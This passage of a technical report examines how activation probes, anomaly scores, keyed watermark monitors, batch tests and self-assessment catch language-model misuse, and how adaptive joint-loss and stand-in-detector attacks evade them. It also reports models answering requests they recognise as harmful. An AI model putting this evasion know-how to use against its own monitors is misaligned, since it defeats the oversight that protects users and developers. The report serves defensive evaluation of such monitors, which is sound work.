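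The search also seems to have been weak. An attack that ignored the detector fooled the undefended classifier 99% of the time, but the joint attack did so only 79% of the time. Adam and colleagues suspected that the joint loss gave a weaker gradient signal. The detector's score is a difference between probabilities, and probabilities had already caused the first attack on the dropout detector to fail. Carlini and Wagner's method also doesn't limit the size of the change, so an ordinary picture of another digit would be a solution whenever the two classifiers agreed on it. They agreed on 91% of ordinary pictures, so solutions existed and the search missed many of them. The detector also has a false-positive problem, because it wrongly flags about 9% of ordinary pictures, roughly the share on which the classifiers disagreed.

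*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) provides a better-tested case. For each block of layers in an image classifier, its detector records two numbers, the size and direction of the change the block makes to the activation. It passes these numbers to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. The forest learns from labelled attacks, so this detector is closer to a harmfulness probe than to an anomaly score.

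In one study, researchers tried two adaptive attacks on images that had fooled the classifier but not the detector. One attack learned only whether the detector had flagged each attempt. On the ordinary network, it got 16.5% of these images past the detector, compared with 25.7% for a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. On a network they had trained to make attacks easier to detect, the figures were 6.8% and 12.9%.

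The other attack used a joint loss. A forest's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attack first searched for a list of block measurements that the forest would accept. It then changed the image to bring its measurements close to that list while keeping the wrong label. On the specially trained network, 14% of the images got past the detector. Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls to 85% at worst, but this holds only for that network. On the ordinary network, the weaker attack had already reduced detection to about 82%.

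The joint loss is stricter than evasion requires. The attack aims at one particular list, which perhaps no image can produce, even though any list that the forest accepts would be enough. Feature matching avoids this problem by taking its target from a real image of another class. The term for the wrong label also has no hinge, so it continues to affect the optimization after the label is wrong.

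Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for random forests, or a different loss, would probably do better. They also say that they attacked a simpler version of their detector rather than the best one. Their results show that the detector resists two particular searches. Neither paper provides the evidence that persuaded Tramèr and colleagues that asymmetrical training had some real robustness.

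### Success at a fixed false-positive rate

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test in which a probe on a Llama model reduced the attack success rate to 0% by flagging everything, so it also stopped every harmless request.

Bryniarski and colleagues rule this out by fixing the false-positive rate before they count successes. A success rate of 94% at a 5% false-positive rate could mean that every input got the target label and the detector caught 6% of them, or that 94% got the label and the detector caught none. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, since a useless detector can still have high overall accuracy.

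AUROC has a similar weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including ones far too lenient to use. Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 on harmless requests and 4 on harmful ones. Its AUROC is 0.998, and at a 1% false-positive rate it misses 5% of harmful requests. If a change in wording lowers the harmful scores by 0.6, the AUROC falls only to 0.992, but the probe now misses 14%.

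*Latent Undertow* (2026) found this pattern in language models. Typing errors averaging 3.3 characters per prompt lowered a probe's AUROC by about half a percentage point, but they pushed malicious prompts below the fixed threshold more readily than harmless ones above it. Even without typing errors, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 on datasets held out of training.

The tester also has to check that a successful attempt reached the forbidden outcome. Evaluators often use a language model to judge the answers, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that correcting for the judge's mistakes considerably lowers the reported success rates of several attacks. Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 harmless answers is 63%. The paper recommends collecting several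 answers that the judge labels harmful for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### The cost of a second alarm

If an OR rule combines two independent detectors that each flag 1% of ordinary traffic, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or about 2%

On a million ordinary requests, that means 19,900 false alarms instead of 10,000. To keep the total at 1%, each detector can flag only 1 − √0.99 of them, or about 0.5%. For a probe with Gaussian scores, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations above the mean.

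| Independent detectors | Total flagged if each flags 1% | Threshold that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.58 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.88 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.09 |

Adding the second alarm therefore makes each detector only a little less sensitive. In the example with harmful scores centred on 4, the probe with the looser threshold misses about 8% of harmful requests instead of 5%. In the Gaussian model with 4,096 coordinates, the shift that takes an average activation to the anomaly score's threshold grows from 14.6 to 15.4. The defender can also divide the false alarms unequally. If the anomaly score may flag only 0.1% of ordinary traffic, the probe's threshold needs to rise only to 2.37.

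Real detectors are rarely independent. If two detectors each flag 1% of ordinary inputs and tend to flag the same ones, together they flag closer to 1% than to 2%, so a developer should measure the combined rate directly.

Combining detectors causes many more false positives when the individual detectors are poor. Li and Li proposed a chain of detectors, one for each of several layers of an image classifier, that rejects an image if any detector rejects it. When Carlini and Wagner trained the chain to detect their attack, the first detector alone flagged 37% of ordinary images on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, while the whole chain flagged 92% and 98%.

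A fair comparison between a pair of detectors and a probe alone sets both to the same total false-positive rate. If testers add an anomaly score and leave the probe's threshold unchanged, the attack success rate may fall partly because the system now flags more inputs of every kind.

### What a credible evaluation reports

- The combined false-positive rate on realistic ordinary inputs, with every threshold fixed before the attack begins.
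- The share of attempts that reached the forbidden outcome and escaped every detector, counted case by case.
- Results for each detector alone and for the pair, at the same total false-positive rate.
- Results for an attack that ignores the detectors, and the effect of more steps, more random starts and a larger budget on the adaptive attack.
- Evidence that the same search can find a solution that the tester knows to exist.
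- The number of attempts, since even no successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

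## Which defences leave an attacker less room?

A tester with a joint loss usually has several advantages that a defender could take away. The tester knows every parameter of both detectors, can repeatedly attack the same fixed version, submits each input on its own, and has to evade only detectors that read activations.

### A secret direction

Keeping a detector's parameters private is weak protection if an attacker can train a similar one. Carlini and Wagner measured this on handwritten digits by splitting the training data in half and training a detector on each half. The attacker knew the image classifier and one of the detectors. Images that evaded the known detector also evaded the hidden one 84% of the time. The rate rose to 98% when the search pushed each image well past the decision boundary instead of stopping just beyond it. This increased the distortion by 28%, which was still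 too little for people to notice.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, pick the detector's direction at random instead of learning it. A secret key, which works like a password, generates a random direction w in the space of activations. The researchers then fine-tune the language model so that its activations point towards w while it writes a harmful answer and towards −w while it writes a harmless one. The score for each token is the cosine between its activation h and w:

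c = (h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

The training loss sums KL − λc over the tokens of harmful answers and KL + λc over the tokens of harmless ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ is the penalty weight on the cosine c. The cosine term counts for more towards the end of an answer, where harmful content tends to be more explicit. In deployment, the monitor averages c over the answer and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

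Anyone who has the key can treat this monitor as another linear probe. An ordinary probe's direction, though, depends on the model and the data, so an attacker can approximate it by training a second probe on similar data. If the two probes have a cosine of 0.9, lowering the real score by 2 takes a move of 2.2 along the second probe's direction. If an attacker without the key guesses this monitor's direction at random, the guess and the real direction will typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude in 4,096 dimensions. The same reduction would then take a move of 128, and half the time that move would raise the real score instead.

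Under the threat model, the attacker has the original model, the full method and unlimited queries to the watermarked model, and can build any number of stand-in detectors with other keys. But the attacker does not have the real key, cannot query the real detector, and never learns whether it flagged anything.

The next table gives evasion rates for AutoDAN, an automated attack, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The evasion rate is the share of harmful answers that a monitor misses, here at a 1% false-positive rate. LlamaGuard and QwenGuard are separate language models that judge text. The researchers trained the probe on the same data and layers as the watermark.

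| Monitor | Attack ignores the monitor | Attack targets a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 90% | 85% |
| QwenGuard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The paper's main comparison shows a drop from 79% to 37%, a relative reduction of 53%. The probe's row is also good evidence that a key helps, because a stand-in probe made evasion easier while a stand-in watermark did not.

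But the stand-in watermark made evasion much harder, which is odd. Aremu and colleagues say that evading one key doesn't transfer to another, but that should leave the evasion rate near 68% instead of almost halving it. An attacker who knew these results would ignore the watermark. If we judge each monitor by the worse of its two results, the watermark misses 68% and the best guard model 88%, so the watermark misses only 23% fewer. But the two columns may not be fully comparable, because the researchers chose the prompts for the first by how the original, unwatermarked model answered.

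The paper also tests a stronger attacker who uses four stand-in keys at once. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 evaded all four detectors, and six of those 16 also evaded a fifth detector with a different key. The paper reports this as an end-to-end success rate of 0.6%, but an attacker would submit only the 16, so the more relevant success rate is 37.5% (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%).

Some attacks probably evade every key because the watermark depends on features the model already has. If those features don't register an answer as harmful, the watermark will be weak whatever its direction. The researchers likewise suspect that the remaining evasions come from answers that activate the watermark only weakly under any key.

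The monitor takes almost no extra computation to run, and the fine-tuning took about four hours on one GPU. Scores on seven standard benchmarks changed little; the largest drop was 2.2 percentage points, on a programming test. Managing the key is harder. Prompts selected to evade one key's detector evaded it every time, by construction, so a leaked key removes the protection. Replacing the key means fine-tuning the model again and resetting the threshold. The watermarked weights must stay secret too, because someone who had them could probably recover the direction by fitting a probe. The paper makes no claims about attackers who can query the detector or have white-box access, so it doesn't test the watermark against the kind of joint loss this report covers.

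Secrecy also disadvantages honest users, who can't learn when the monitor has flagged them. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 silently switched some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model, and that Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible after researchers complained. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to get right because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause few false positives. It called choosing a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". A developer who uses a keyed monitor can at least publish everything except the key.

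### Training on attacks against the detector

A defender can also look for a detector's weak spots first and train it on them. This is adversarial training applied to the detector, and Lapid and colleagues write it as a minimax game:

min over φ of the average of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L_cls(x + δ) + L_det(x + δ; φ) ] }

Here φ stands for the detector's parameters and δ for the change to an image x. L_cls is large when the classifier gives the wrong label, and L_det is large when the detector misses the attack. The inner maximisation is a joint attack within the perturbation budget ε, and the outer minimisation adjusts the detector to catch the resulting attacks. In practice, the trainer alternates between these two steps.

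In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) tested an early joint attack that weighted the classifier's loss by 1 − σ and the detector's by σ. Against a detector trained only on ordinary attacks, a σ of 0.3 or 0.4 brought the detector's accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing and the image classifier's accuracy below 30%. The researchers then trained a detector on joint attacks, with σ drawn at random each time, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ they tried. They had worried that training would cycle, with the detector forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones, but it was stable. Even so, 70% is far too low for practical use, since a detector whose errors were evenly split would flag 30% of ordinary images.

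Lapid and colleagues report far better results. Their detectors started with an AUROC of 1.00 on the ordinary attacks used to train them. The selective and orthogonal attacks described earlier cut the average to about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and to about 0 on two other datasets. An AUROC near 0 means that nearly every attack looked more ordinary to the detector than nearly every ordinary image. Retraining on orthogonal attacks raised the averages to 0.98 or higher. At a 5% false-positive rate, it reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from about 85% to 1–2%.

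Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to doubt these figures. The image classifiers mislabelled about 7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the detectors wrongly flagged 5%, and at most about 2% of attacks succeeded, so the robust risk with detection is at most 14% at a limit of 16/255 per pixel. If this held against every attack, the theorem implies that there would be a classifier with at least 86% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the best one in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.3%. A better attack would probably succeed more often.

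Lapid and colleagues tested the detectors with full white-box access, but only against the attack used in training and a close relative of it. They also note that the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value after retraining. That could mean the detectors are robust, but the loss would also level off if the attacker's search got stuck.

How well this kind of training works depends on its inner attack. In one experiment by Metzen and colleagues, a detector trained on a simple one-step attack was 89% accurate on that attack but only 61% accurate on a stronger one. A detector trained on another strong attack was between 81% and 91% accurate on all five attacks they tried. Carlini and Wagner found that the same type of detector caught 99% of simple attacks and, as mentioned earlier, 81% of their own, stronger attacks.

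The size of the changes in the training attacks also matters. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on large changes often missed small ones. The detectors of Lapid and colleagues, trained on attacks at 16/255, had a milder form of this problem, and attacks that made smaller changes reached success rates of up to 17%.

In a language model, the inner attack would have to search over tokens, which is slow and often gets stuck, so the risk of training against a weak attack is greater. The method also doesn't suit an activation anomaly score, which uses no examples of attacks. A defender could train the probe this way and use the anomaly score to detect attacks that the training missed.

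Training takes far more computation than usual because every round needs new attacks on both networks. Lapid and colleagues kept this manageable by using only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. After training, the detector runs as fast as before.

### Testing traffic in batches

The detectors described so far judge each request separately, so an attacker can try again after every failure. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing many requests together. A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Here the two sets are activations from traffic known to be free of attacks and activations from recent requests.

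Checking for an unusual number of scores just inside a detector's threshold could work well against attacks that use a joint loss. Hinge terms fall to zero at the threshold, so successful attacks will often have scores just inside it. One such score is unremarkable, but ordinary traffic rarely contains many of them.

The main difficulty is dilution, because most requests in a batch are harmless. Suppose ordinary requests have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attacks score 2 higher on average. A monitor that judges requests one at a time, with a 1% false-positive rate, catches 37% of these attacks. In a batch of n requests, if a share p are attacks, the batch's mean score rises by 2p. The mean of an ordinary batch has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For an even chance of detection, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary batches, the defender needs

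2p = 2.33/√n, so n = (1.16/p)²

| Share of requests that are attacks | Requests needed | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 135 | 14 |
| 1% | about 13,500 | 135 |
| 0.1% | about 1.35 million | 1,350 |

Diluting the attacks tenfold makes the necessary batch a hundred times larger. By the time the test detects the attacks, the model may already have answered all 1,350 of them. Testing each customer's traffic separately would reduce the dilution, unless the attacker spreads requests over many accounts. This example also assumes that the defender knows which score to watch. Without that knowledge, a test will usually need more data.

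An earlier batch test, proposed by Grosse and colleagues, failed even without dilution. It measures the difference between two sets of images using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, then shuffles the images between the sets many times and checks how often the shuffled sets differ as much. Carlini and Wagner gave it sets made up entirely of altered images, which they had not designed to evade the test. It found no significant difference with 100 images on MNIST or with 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

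The new test learns which features of a language model's activations to compare. On a set of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the features that differ, which should help people find the suspicious requests in a batch. These features split the jailbreaks into two nearly perpendicular groups, elaborately framed prompts and direct ones, so a single refusal direction would not describe them all.

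The paper's abstract doesn't mention any drawbacks or any test against an attacker who knows about the method. Besides the delay, one likely drawback is false alarms from harmless changes in traffic, such as a new customer who writes in another language. The defender also needs reference traffic that is free of attacks.

Adding up evidence across a conversation doesn't help if the individual messages contain none. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a monitor that worked this way caught 12% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless conversations.

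### Adding a different kind of review

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of review that Anthropic has added, in which Claude itself assesses each conversation. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude writes an assessment that the user doesn't see. The assessment states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and the reasons for its judgement.

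At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for attacks that both miss.

A model that has just given a harmful answer may still recognise that the request was harmful if asked. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that models often answered requests that they correctly identified as harmful when asked. This happened up to 30% of the time with Claude 3.7 and more than half the time with Mistral Large.

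Self-assessment needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results. It adds less than 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system. Anthropic says that an earlier classifier, which read both sides of the conversation, cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased computation by 50%. The later system of Cunningham and colleagues, which uses a probe as its first stage, reduced that classifier's computation by a factor of 40.

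The quality of self-assessment depends heavily on the model. 凤凰网 reports that across four model sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell, which is encouraging for a defence against new kinds of misuse.

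Results were much weaker when attackers could react. When self-assessment blocked conversations as they happened, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because each block showed attackers what to change. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. Every night, the system groups flags by organisation, and the safety team reviews accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. One such review traced more than 100,000 serious violations to a single customer. Neither source gives a success rate for attackers who know about the background version and try to mislead it.

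Like activation watermarking, background review gives the attacker no feedback, but it acts only after the model has answered. It also creates work for reviewers, who must sort real misuse from false alarms, so the priority scores and the grouping by organisation are essential.

Reviewing conversations later also requires storing them, which some business customers don't allow Anthropic to do. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. The system has been in public testing since November 2026.

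The main weakness of self-assessment is its lack of independence. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that has misled the model may also mislead its assessment, because the same weights produce both the response and the assessment. Self-assessment also starts from stored results that the model computes from its activations, so feature matching that comes close to a harmless conversation's activations could weaken self-assessment, the probe and the anomaly score at once. A separate classifier that reads the text doesn't share this weakness, although it can make its own mistakes.

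More layers usually mean more false alarms, as in the earlier calculation for two detectors, unless a flag only triggers a closer look. Anthropic uses its probe this way, so the probe can flag more harmless requests without causing refusals. Anthropic also lists access controls among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5. These restrict who may use the model and for what, so an attacker can't get around them just by optimising a prompt.
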